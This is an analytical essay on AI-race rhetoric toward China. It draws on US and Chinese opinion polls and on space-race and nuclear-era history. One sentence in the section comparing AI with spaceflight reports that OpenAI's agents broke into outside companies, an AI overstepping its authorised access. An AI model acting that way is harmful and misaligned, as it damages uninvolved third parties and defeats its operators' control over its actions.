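Polls can also measure how important people consider each goal without making them trade one for another. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a poll commissioned in March by the Human Artistry Campaign, an artists'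 coalition that, unlike AP-NORC, had an interest in the result. Many Americans seem to care about competing with China, but more seem to worry about losing control of AI.

### The choice of answers

The answer options in a poll can change its results more than Zhang and Dafoe's messages did. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support for banning local data centers was 57 percent, but it was only 38 percent when the poll offered safety standards as an alternative. Many people apparently supported a ban because it was the only safeguard offered.

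The AI Policy Institute reports that it also asked people to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. They preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63 to 17 percent. An advocate could therefore cite these figures honestly either for or against the claim that Americans favor a ban.

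Similar differences appear when pollsters ask which party handles AI better. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent, with 13 percent saying without prompting that there was no difference. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party, and Democrats led by only 23 to 21. Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll that month, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Many voters evidently have no firm opinion about which party handles AI better, but will name a party if the pollster seems to want an answer.

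The introduction to a survey question can also influence people's answers. In a survey on AI and China in May 2026, the advocacy group American Compass told people that the United States had "opened free trade with China and built a close economic relationship" before asking whether this had been good or bad. A pollster would have to leave out the introduction for a random half of the sample to find out whether it changed the answers.

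### The missing question about a mutual slowdown

These pollsters asked Americans to choose between caution and speed, or between safety and leading in AI. None asked about a mutual slowdown, although Anthropic and employees of several labs wanted the means to carry one out.

The closest evidence is still Zhang and Dafoe's survey question about cooperating with China, which mentioned common safety standards. Among people who read no further message, 49 percent agreed with cooperating, even if it meant giving up some American advantages, and 16 percent disagreed. Those answers are eight years old, and both AI and relations with China have changed a great deal since.

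A pollster could fill this gap by asking three randomly assigned groups whether they support the same limit on AI development. The first group's question would not mention China, the second's would add "even if China gets ahead", and the third's would add "if China verifiably accepts the same limit". If support were lower in the second group than in the first but recovered in the third, people would be objecting to losing the lead rather than to slowing down. If support stayed low in the third group, people might doubt that China would keep its word, or might not want a slowdown on any terms. A follow-up question about trust could distinguish these two explanations.

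### Americans and Chinese on regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China, who were asked identical questions. Agreement that AI requires regulation was strong in all seven countries, and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two invented proposals. Each proposal favored safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked at the national or international level. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could work out how much each one added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

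Across all seven countries, safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals that favored safety about 56 percent of the time and those that favored innovation about 44 percent. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

| Feature | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Clear preference for safety | Leans toward safety, but not significantly |
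| Governments or companies | Governments | Governments |
| National or international rules | No clear preference | National |

The Chinese result on safety had a p-value of 0.072. If Chinese people had no preference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence of a small preference for safety, and it does not show that Chinese people prefer innovation.

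The answers about international rules have more bearing on a mutual slowdown. People in the US and China did not prefer international rules to national ones, while people in the other five countries did. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where public preferences reflect a country's competitive position. Talk of a race or of containment could have contributed to the difference, but the proposals did not mention a rival and the researchers did not test for this. Americans were not opposed to international rules, so they might accept a deal that their leaders supported.

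### Why Chinese answers are hard to compare

Chinese people sound much more optimistic about AI than Americans do. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. In a 2024 survey of 1,028 students at China's two leading universities, 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 7.5 percent disagreed (Corvino and Li, 2024, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*). People can evidently be optimistic about AI and still want rules, since support for regulation is also very high in China.

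Some of the reported optimism may be fear. Asterisk argues that the two can look the same from outside in people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who hurries to learn AI because he is afraid of losing his job may give the same survey answers as one who is excited about the technology.

Self-censorship could affect some answers more than others. Preferring to leave AI to companies means disagreeing with the Chinese state's claim to authority over it, so some respondents in China may have chosen government control to avoid expressing dissent. The choice between safety and innovation is less sensitive, because official policy endorses both. That policy could also help explain why Chinese respondents had only a weak preference between the two, since people who have often heard that development and security belong together may see little reason to choose.

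Researchers can use a list experiment to reduce the bias that arises when people are reluctant to reveal their views. They show one random group several harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal their own view. A statement such as "China should slow its AI development if the United States does too" would suit this method.

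Respondents may also have different risks in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese respondent may be thinking of fraud or data theft while an American is thinking of a machine that escapes control. Lundgren and Tallberg reduced this difference by asking about AI at work, in policing and in war, and by describing benefits and risks each time. But none of their examples involved labs training ever more powerful models, the activity a slowdown would restrict.

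Trust in government is another possible explanation, because people who expect officials to manage a technology well may worry less about its risks and also support regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation after controlling for differences between countries. Trust could still help explain why averages differ between countries, but the subject is particularly sensitive in China, where some people may not have answered the trust question frankly either.

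### From one message to years of speeches

Experiments have shown that a short text can slightly change opinion on AI competition with China, and polls suggest that changing the answer options can shift results by almost 20 points. The claim that years of official race talk have made Americans less willing to accept caution is an inference. Official speeches could affect opinion more than a paragraph in a survey does, because people hear the message many times and from leaders they trust, or less, because people forget, ignore politics or hear the opposite from someone else.

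A weak experimental result could mean that race talk does not persuade people, or that it had persuaded those open to it years earlier, so one more message added nothing. The second explanation is less likely for an experiment in 2018 than for one today, when far more people have heard that the country is in a race.

Polls give some reason to doubt that Americans simply accept what officials say about the race. In June 2026, a month after Trump said the United States was leading everybody, only 12 percent of adults told Pew that it was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent said China was ahead. Among Republicans, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. The idea that China is ahead also predates the current administration. In 2018, 53 percent of the people Zhang and Dafoe asked about China rated its AI research above average or better, compared with 46 percent of those they asked about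 the United States.

Believing that China is ahead could make people impatient with caution, just as a small lead makes developers less careful in the formal models. But EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* suggests that a slipping US lead could strengthen calls for regulation, because lawmakers see foreign dominance as a security threat. Large majorities still ask for rules, whatever effect the belief has.

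Voters also seem to recognize the president's priority without sharing it. In *Trump and AI*, 55 percent of respondents thought he put innovation ahead of safety, and 13 percent thought the opposite. Yet 73 percent of Republicans put safety first themselves, and 18 percent chose innovation. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, although the administration had promised to win the race for most of the year in between. In 2024, an AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME had already found most voters skeptical of unregulated racing.

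The gap between the parties is the best sign that official language might influence public opinion. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. But Republicans may have held such views before they heard Trump's, and may support him partly because he shares them. Presidential speeches can also push the parties in opposite directions, which would hide the effect in the national average. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people shortly before and after a major speech and comparing those who heard about it with those who did not.

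### Whether opinion reaches developers

Even if race talk changed public opinion, developers might not respond. Elections are the most visible way for public opinion to affect them. In Quinnipiac's poll five weeks before the 2026 midterms, 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Earlier, in January, 55 percent of voters in contested Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19 percent were more excited than concerned, according to AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. Neither result shows how many votes the issue changed, because a voter who prefers a cautious candidate on AI may still choose based on the cost of living.

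Between elections, legislators have been slow to act on what voters tell pollsters. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. Trump signed an order for voluntary review the same month. Garekar reported that in mid-September congressional leaders said something should be done about AI but had no firm plans, even though the public was souring on AI and the election was less than seven weeks away.

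The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws did match public opinion. In the AI Policy Institute's poll a year later, only 16 percent of voters would have barred states from regulating AI. Senators had other reasons to protect state powers, so they may not have been following the public. The match still suggests that industry's China argument is weakest when a measure would remove rules without replacing them.

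Customers could influence developers more quickly than voters can, by avoiding companies they consider reckless. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in 2026, and that trust in businesses' use of AI slipped. But people who worry about AI often keep using it. In the Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried, seven points more than two years earlier, while the share using AI at least monthly had risen by six points in six months. Sales alone would therefore give a lab little reason to slow down.

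Lab employees are closer to the decisions than the public is, and labs compete hard to keep them, but their views may differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Many lab employees fit that description, yet more than 1,200 signed the July statement asking for ways to pace AI. Signing was voluntary, so the number of signatures does not show what most of their colleagues think. A confidential survey inside the labs could ask employees how much longer they would be willing to delay a model if only American competitors did the same, and then if Chinese competitors did too.

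## The space race: public support, schedule pressure and safety

Polls about AI cover only a few years of race talk. But the race between the United States and the Soviet Union to reach the Moon is over, and historians can now compare the public speeches with private records. People who write about AI often draw three claims from it: that race language wins lasting public support, that it makes engineers careless, and that leaders who declare a race cannot get out of it.

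### Sputnik and Eisenhower's attempt at calm

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower tried to keep Americans from treating it as a defeat. According to American Heritage, he refused a senator's demand for a special session of Congress and would not give a televised speech, for fear of seeming "alarmist". On October 9 he told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air", as quoted in NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*.

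Historians disagree about how much Sputnik frightened the public. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect and finds that the administration misjudged the public's reaction. The space historian Roger Launius says in *Sputnik Moments* that the satellite surprised people but did not make them panic. The uproar built over several days as commentators worked out what Sputnik meant for national security, so commentators and politicians probably did much to create it.

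Eisenhower could not stop the outcry over Sputnik in the American press. The outcry encouraged Moscow to go ahead with a second Sputnik and pushed Eisenhower to expand his own satellite plans, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*. A year after the first launch, the government turned its aeronautics committee into the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). A president's calm message may fail once the press and the opposition have adopted an alarming one.

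### Was Apollo worth its cost?

President Kennedy took the opposite approach. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The program, called Apollo, is now widely seen as an example of national unity.

The polls do not support that memory. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that throughout the 1960s between 45 and 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. More than half favored paying to send astronauts to the Moon in only one poll, in October 1965. The table adds Harris polls reported by HuffPost and The New Atlantis, and two recent results from AP-NORC's *Space Exploration* (2019) and Edwards-Levy, in *Would you go to the moon?*

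| Date | Question | Favorable | Unfavorable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1965 | Raise or cut the space budget? | 16% | About 33% | Launius |
| 1967 | Support the goal of a Moon landing? | 43% | 46% | HuffPost |
| July 1969 | Was Apollo worth its cost? | 53% | Not given | Launius |
| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% | 56% | The New Atlantis |
| May 2019 | Has the space program justified its cost? | 60% | 38% | AP-NORC |
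| After the Artemis II launch | Is sending people into space worth the cost? | 62% | 34% | Edwards-Levy |

In the 1960s, a majority thought Apollo was worth the money only in July 1969, the month of the first landing. The share was much lower in April 1970, although that poll's question reminded people of the price, which probably reduced support. Today's majorities are judging Apollo after it succeeded, and they no longer have to pay for it.

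In 1963, Philip Abelson, the editor of the journal *Science*, conducted an informal survey and found that an overwhelming number of scientists also opposed the project, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Abelson expected it to produce "two or three television spectaculars" and little of lasting value.

The polls cannot rule out that support would have been even lower without a Soviet rival, but years of race talk did not produce a stable majority for the spending. Launius concludes that Kennedy chose the Moon for reasons of Cold War politics and that public acquiescence was enough to sustain the program. This should not reassure critics of race talk about AI, because it means a government can run a race for years without persuading most people that it is worth the cost.

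### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, a few weeks before the first planned crewed Apollo flight, a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee as they rehearsed the launch in their capsule on the pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. An electrical arc most probably started the fire, which used up the oxygen in less than half a minute. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and the rising pressure held it shut.

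*Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, by NASA's own Apollo 204 Review Board, lists failures of design, workmanship and management. The capsule had faulty wiring, a lot of flammable material and no fire protection. The contractor, North American Aviation, delivered it with 113 significant engineering orders outstanding. NASA issued a 209-page revision of the test procedure the evening before the test, too late for the staff to learn it, though the board found that this did not contribute to the accident. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by. The board did not name schedule pressure as a cause.

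Unfinished work and last-minute paperwork are common in rushed programs, but bad management can cause them even without a deadline. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) instead emphasizes the "overconfidence and complacency" that years of success with pure oxygen had produced. Apollo's engineers were not alone in misjudging the danger, since a fire in an Air Force oxygen chamber killed two airmen within days of the Apollo fire. Even the slow hatch was chosen for safety, because its designers feared that a quick-opening one might open by accident in space.

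The best evidence of schedule pressure comes from James Webb, NASA's administrator. He told the committee in November 1967 that the redesigned capsule included changes based partly on knowledge that NASA had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". One change he mentioned was the removal of flammable material, which the committee considered the most important improvement. His wording leaves it unclear whether NASA had known how to do this before the fire. If it had, it left out the change most likely to save the crew in order to keep to its schedule.

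The deadline had also reduced testing. In 1963 George Mueller, NASA's new head of crewed spaceflight, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He cut the planned uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, from six to three, and NASA eventually flew only two, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. Despite the reduced testing, no crew died on a Saturn V. A race can therefore make an organization less careful without causing an accident, so accidents are a poor measure of how much caution it has given up.

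### The loss of Soyuz 1

Schedule pressure is easier to show on the Soviet side. On April 23, 1967, Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. All three uncrewed tests had failed. One capsule was destroyed during its return, one rocket exploded on the pad, and the third capsule came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, a history based on mission transcripts and Russian memoirs, describes how the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Dmitry Ustinov, the party official who oversaw the space program, applied political pressure to fly. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had completed ten Gemini missions, and the May Day holiday was approaching.

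Soyuz 1 developed faults in orbit, and on the way down its main parachute jammed in its container. The reserve parachute tangled with the small parachute meant to pull out the main one, and Komarov hit the ground at 144 kilometers per hour. The second part of *Fifty years later* explains that a pressure difference between the cabin and the container caused the jam. None of the three test capsules had come down intact enough to reproduce this. Soviet officials did not wait for a successful uncrewed flight, which would probably have exposed the fault.

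Most of the designers consulted recommended going straight to a crewed mission. At least three people objected and were outvoted, though none of them suspected the parachute. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, the notes of the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, indicate that Komarov himself had pressed for crewed flights as soon as possible. Mishin denied in 1990 that deadlines had led his deputies into error, but he had run the bureau that built the ship. Ambition inside the program and pressure from above both favored an early crewed flight, and the two may combine in the same way in an AI lab whose researchers want to be first.

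### How NASA could stop and still win

After the fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months, until Apollo 7 in October 1968. It designed a new hatch, restricted flammable materials and set up a flight safety office independent of the program's managers. Apollo 11 still landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

Three men had died on a launch pad, so nobody could deny that the capsule was unsafe. NASA also had no American competitor in the race to the Moon, so it could ground its astronauts without losing business. Apollo's funding was fairly secure. Congress gave NASA $511 million less than it requested for fiscal year 1968, but only $50 million of the cut fell on Apollo. After the accident, the program's estimated total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent, mostly because launches were spread over a longer period.

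The Soviet Union stopped too. It grounded crewed Soyuz flights for 18 months while engineers rebuilt the parachute system, according to the history website Space Odyssey Hub. A secretive program could evidently halt as well as an open one. But both programs halted only after deaths, despite earlier warnings. Three Soviet test flights had failed, and in December 1965 Apollo's program director, General Samuel Phillips, had sent North American a severe critique of its management. NASA judged that the company had since improved.

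The American halt also set NASA back less than it might appear. NASA had originally aimed to land in late 1967 or early 1968, which left about two years to spare. It kept launching uncrewed rockets during the halt, including the first Saturn V. The lunar module, which would carry two men to the surface, was not ready until the summer of 1969, so a faster return to crewed flight would probably not have brought the landing forward. NASA's halt was therefore more like delaying the release of an AI model than pausing its development. Once Soyuz was grounded, NASA also had less reason to fear that the Soviets would overtake it during the delay.

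Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were willing to miss the deadline. They wrote in the committee's report that the date was not "immutable" and that landing in the 1970s would not be a political or technical disaster. The full committee called the target date essential for managing the program but said safety must come first.

### Kennedy looks for a way out

Kennedy was privately less interested in the Moon than his speeches suggested. On November 21, 1962, he met Webb and other officials to discuss whether an extra $400 million would bring the landing forward. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records him calling the program "in a sense a race" and saying, "I'm not that interested in space." He thought only the hope of beating the Soviets could justify spending so much so quickly.

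Webb doubted that the money would save much time. His colleague Robert Seamans warned that if a crash program ran into trouble, it could take longer than a better-paced one. NASA's leaders thus resisted pressure to hurry even while the president was telling them they were in a race.

Kennedy's doubts had grown by September 1963. In a recording released by the John F. Kennedy Library (2011), he asked Webb why the country should spend "that kind of dough" on a Moon landing. He worried that the program would look like a stunt unless they could find a military use for it.

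Kennedy had considered cooperating with the Soviets almost from the start. Ten days after announcing the Moon goal in 1961, he suggested a joint mission to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, but Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy tried again in September 1963, after a new treaty limiting nuclear tests. His adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote to him that if the two countries cooperated, "the pressure comes off", and that Washington could easily argue that its crash effort had made the Soviets ready to cooperate. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership* reports that Kennedy also asked Webb whether he could keep people at NASA from undercutting the idea. On September 20, at the United Nations, Kennedy proposed exploring a joint expedition to the Moon and asked why the first flight there should be a matter of national competition.

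Congress reacted badly to the offer. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget, wrote to Kennedy the next day to ask whether he still wanted a strong space program. Kennedy assured him that the offer was no excuse for "slackening". Another subcommittee chairman, Olin Teague, told his staff that he would "just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas". Around the same time, Thomas's subcommittee came within one vote of cutting Kennedy's $5.7 billion request for NASA to $4.2 billion, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. In December, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

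Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that Soviet diplomats at the UN seemed delighted and that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good". The government in Moscow made no official comment. Khrushchev's son later wrote that his father had been generally receptive, but the Soviet missile forces firmly opposed working with the Americans.

At the time of the offer, the Soviet Union had not committed itself to landing a man on the Moon. It was competing hard in space, but its leaders did not believe that the Americans were serious about Apollo, and they did not approve a landing until August 1964. A Soviet engineer suggested that an American test launch in May 1964 might have persuaded the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, to push for a landing, though the historian Asif Siddiqi considers Korolev's reasons unclear. If the engineer was right, the United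 States helped start the race it had already declared. Rendall and colleagues fear it could do the same with China.

Kennedy could change his message, but he could not easily bring Congress with him. Legislators had approved enormous sums to beat the Soviets, and cooperation weakened the reason for spending them. Rumors that Moscow had dropped out of the race had already encouraged budget cuts. Kennedy died two months after the speech, so nobody knows whether he could have overcome the opposition. A president who stopped calling AI a race would threaten fewer budgets, because private companies pay for most AI development. But he would still have to answer allies who had defended light regulation as a way to win.

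### Open and secret failures

When Kennedy announced the Moon goal, he said the United States was taking an additional risk by acting "in full view of the world" (*The Goal of Sending a Man to the Moon*). After the Apollo 1 fire, that openness helped NASA correct its faults. The review board submitted its report within 11 weeks, and senators questioned the agency's leaders in hearings. Once the defects were on public record, flying too soon would have damaged NASA's reputation more than waiting.

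NASA was much less open about problems that had not yet killed anyone. It had not told Congress about Phillips's critique of North American. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it after the fire, officials said they knew of no such report, and the committee first obtained it from an unofficial source. Brooke and Percy worried that without the disaster, important failings might never have become known. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI labs could help at this earlier stage, when a company knows about a problem but the public does not.

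Soviet media announced Komarov's death the same day and blamed tangled parachute lines, as the CIA's *Death of Soviet Cosmonaut Komarov* (1967) records, but officials kept the details secret for decades. Engineers privately shared another explanation, that a factory error had left the inside of the parachute container rough and sticky. Fear for their jobs helped keep it out of the official account. The head of the parachute institute was dismissed, although the engineers' explanation cleared his organization. The official repairs included polishing the container's walls, so they may have dealt with the factory error without anyone having to admit it.

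The Soviets launched Soyuz 1 even though secrecy should have made it easier to delay. Weeks before the flight, the head of cosmonaut training, Nikolai Kamanin, told Warsaw Radio that they were not tied to any date and that American haste had caused the Apollo deaths. NASA, by contrast, paused crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire despite its public deadline. Private pressure from superiors can be harder to resist than a public promise, because outsiders have no chance to argue for waiting.

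### Differences from AI

Anyone could tell whether a man had landed on the Moon and returned, and NASA's managers could calculate how much delay would still let them meet their deadline, the end of the 1960s. AI developers have no agreed finish line, so a lab cannot make the same calculation about how long it can safely wait, and it will not reach a point where everyone agrees that the race is over.

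Both space programs also belonged to governments. Webb could ground every American astronaut, and NASA's contracts were not fixed-price, so the government paid for much of the delay. An AI lab that stops training bears the cost itself and may lose customers to another American company. The US government could reproduce some of NASA's advantages with rules that bind all the labs at once, but it would be regulating competing businesses rather than managing its own program.

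The harm from a failed spacecraft fell mostly on its crew, who had chosen a dangerous job. AI accidents can affect people who never agreed to take part, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies. They may also be harder to notice and contain than a fire on a launch pad. After losing a crew, NASA and the Soviet Union could each ground the spacecraft and rebuild it. A developer cannot count on doing the same after a serious AI accident, especially if others have already copied the model.

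## The nuclear era: restraint and the charge of weakness

The Soviet Union lost prestige when Americans reached the Moon first, but the people who built nuclear weapons thought the loser of their race might lose a war. That is closer to what some officials and developers now fear about AI. Some of the weapons builders wanted to stop, or to offer the rival an agreement that both sides would stop, and historians can now read much of what their governments said in response.

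### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave the Los Alamos laboratory and return to Britain. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds at that point.

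Germany had also been the main motive for many of Rotblat's colleagues. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that those who stayed most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. He wrote this about 40 years later, so it is only a rough guide to their motives, but it suggests that people may start a dangerous project because of a rival and continue it for other reasons.

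Some officials already saw the Soviet Union, then an American ally, as the rival. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore could not consider his reasons when they decided whether to stay.

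### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, then urged an intensive effort to build the "super", or hydrogen bomb. In this weapon, an atomic bomb ignites fusion in heavy hydrogen. Adding more of this cheap fuel makes the explosion larger, with no inherent limit.

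The AEC asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. All eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a concerted program had a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Their main objection was that the weapon could devastate hundreds of square miles and would kill civilians on a vast scale. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and they recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use.

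They disagreed about what to promise. Six wanted an unqualified, unilateral commitment never to build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge, so that the American promise could depend on the Soviet reply.

Everyone expected the objection that Moscow would build the hydrogen bomb anyway. The majority answered that an American program would not deter the Soviets from building it, and that the United States could retaliate effectively with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that a pledge could work without inspectors, because no country could be sure that its design worked without a full test, and other countries could probably detect one from a distance.

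In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, Senator Brien McMahon pointed to an apparent contradiction in the case against the super. He asked why it was so objectionable if atomic bombs could do the same job, and how the country could do without it if it was far more destructive. He calculated that one super might destroy as large an area as 143 atomic bombs. But he also reported that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, which helps the committee's case against the super. If existing bombs can already destroy the enemy's main cities, a new weapon can kill many more people without being a much more useful deterrent.

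McMahon dismissed a Soviet promise without inspection as "a mere paper pledge" and said that disarmament by example suggested an "appeasement psychology", a reference to the concessions Britain and France had made to Hitler. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation, and added that reversing it later might look like a sign of hostile intent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession of the weapon "intolerable" and said American restraint would not stop others from developing it.

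### Truman's decision

On January 31, 1950, President Truman met three advisers to decide whether the US should develop the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Kennedy, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" The advisers nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman had made up his mind beforehand, according to Oxford University Press.

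Public race talk cannot explain much of this decision, because the government kept the debate secret until shortly before it ended. The race argument had its effect in private, on people who already distrusted Moscow. Truman also announced the result quietly, telling Americans in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work on all forms of atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

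Fear of looking weak probably strengthened the case for building the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon had hinted to the White House that Congress might react badly if Truman refused. Some scientists who disliked the bomb also accepted the case for it once the debate became public. TIME reported that the chemist Harold Urey said he was very unhappy to conclude that the United States should build the bomb, but that the country should not "intentionally lose the armaments race".

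Waiting might have been safer than Truman's advisers thought. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged the committee's advice basically correct. In his worst case, the United States did nothing until the Soviets' first thermonuclear test in August 1953. At the pace of the real program, Americans would then have exploded a full-scale hydrogen bomb in April 1956, about five months after the Soviets exploded theirs. They would also have had many more atomic bombs in the meantime.

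Bundy found York's technical case persuasive but thought it would not have protected a president politically. If Truman had held back alone and the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough, he would have suffered severe political damage even if the military balance had barely changed. The formal models leave out the political harm to a leader who seems to be losing, which is separate from any harm to the country from actually losing.

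Bundy's main complaint was that nobody offered Truman the mutual option. No official studied the Fermi-Rabi proposal, and Fermi and Rabi did not campaign for it. Oppenheimer had warned a colleague that any arms control plan less strict than the existing American proposal would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. The opportunity disappeared in November 1952, when the United States exploded its first full-scale device. Stalin might well have refused, since the little evidence about the Soviet decision shows no hesitation. But Truman's advisers assumed he would refuse, when they could have learned more by asking.

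### Oppenheimer's opposition becomes a charge

Four years later, the Atomic Energy Commission used Oppenheimer's advice against him. In December 1953, its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, suspended his access to secrets in a letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953). Most of the charges concerned his past association with Communists, but Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, persuading other scientists not to work on it and slowing its development.

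In the spring of 1954, two members of a three-man board recommended against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. They accepted that disloyalty had not motivated his conduct on the hydrogen bomb but concluded that "whatever the motivation, the security interests of the U.S. were affected", as quoted in TIME's *The Atom*. Bundy quotes the chairman, Gordon Gray, as wanting advisers to be convinced that the country could not safely have "less than the strongest possible offensive capabilities", a standard that anyone who had sincerely recommended restraint could not easily meet.

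The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) upheld the result for different reasons. It held that Oppenheimer had been entitled to his opinion in 1949 and that this opinion had played no part in the decision. It cited his continuing contact with Communists and his lies to security officers, some of which he had admitted. Strauss, who had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, was by then the commission's chairman. Henry Smyth, the only commissioner to dissent, considered the hydrogen bomb allegations the most important part of the original charges.

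The lies Oppenheimer admitted were a serious problem in themselves, so the case does not prove that the government punished him for his advice. But other scientists could see that officials had listed his advice among the charges. In a protest that the American Institute of Physics published in 1954, scientists warned that an adviser in this position might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Such an effect would be hard to measure, since cautious advisers would leave no record of what they had decided not to say.

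### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Intelligence estimates in the late 1950s suggested that it could have up to 500 within a few years. Senator John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", and Kennedy repeated the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he could not cite them to his critics without revealing the source. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, which meant that the United States was ahead.

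Kennedy was president by then, and his administration still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons, including pressure from the Air Force and the wish for weapons that could survive an attack. But once a claim about a rival's lead has justified a program, people can come to support the program for reasons that don't depend on the claim.

The episode also shows how secrecy can help a false claim persist. American labs can correct some mistakes about Chinese progress much faster than Eisenhower could correct his critics, but only when those mistakes concern models that Chinese developers have released.

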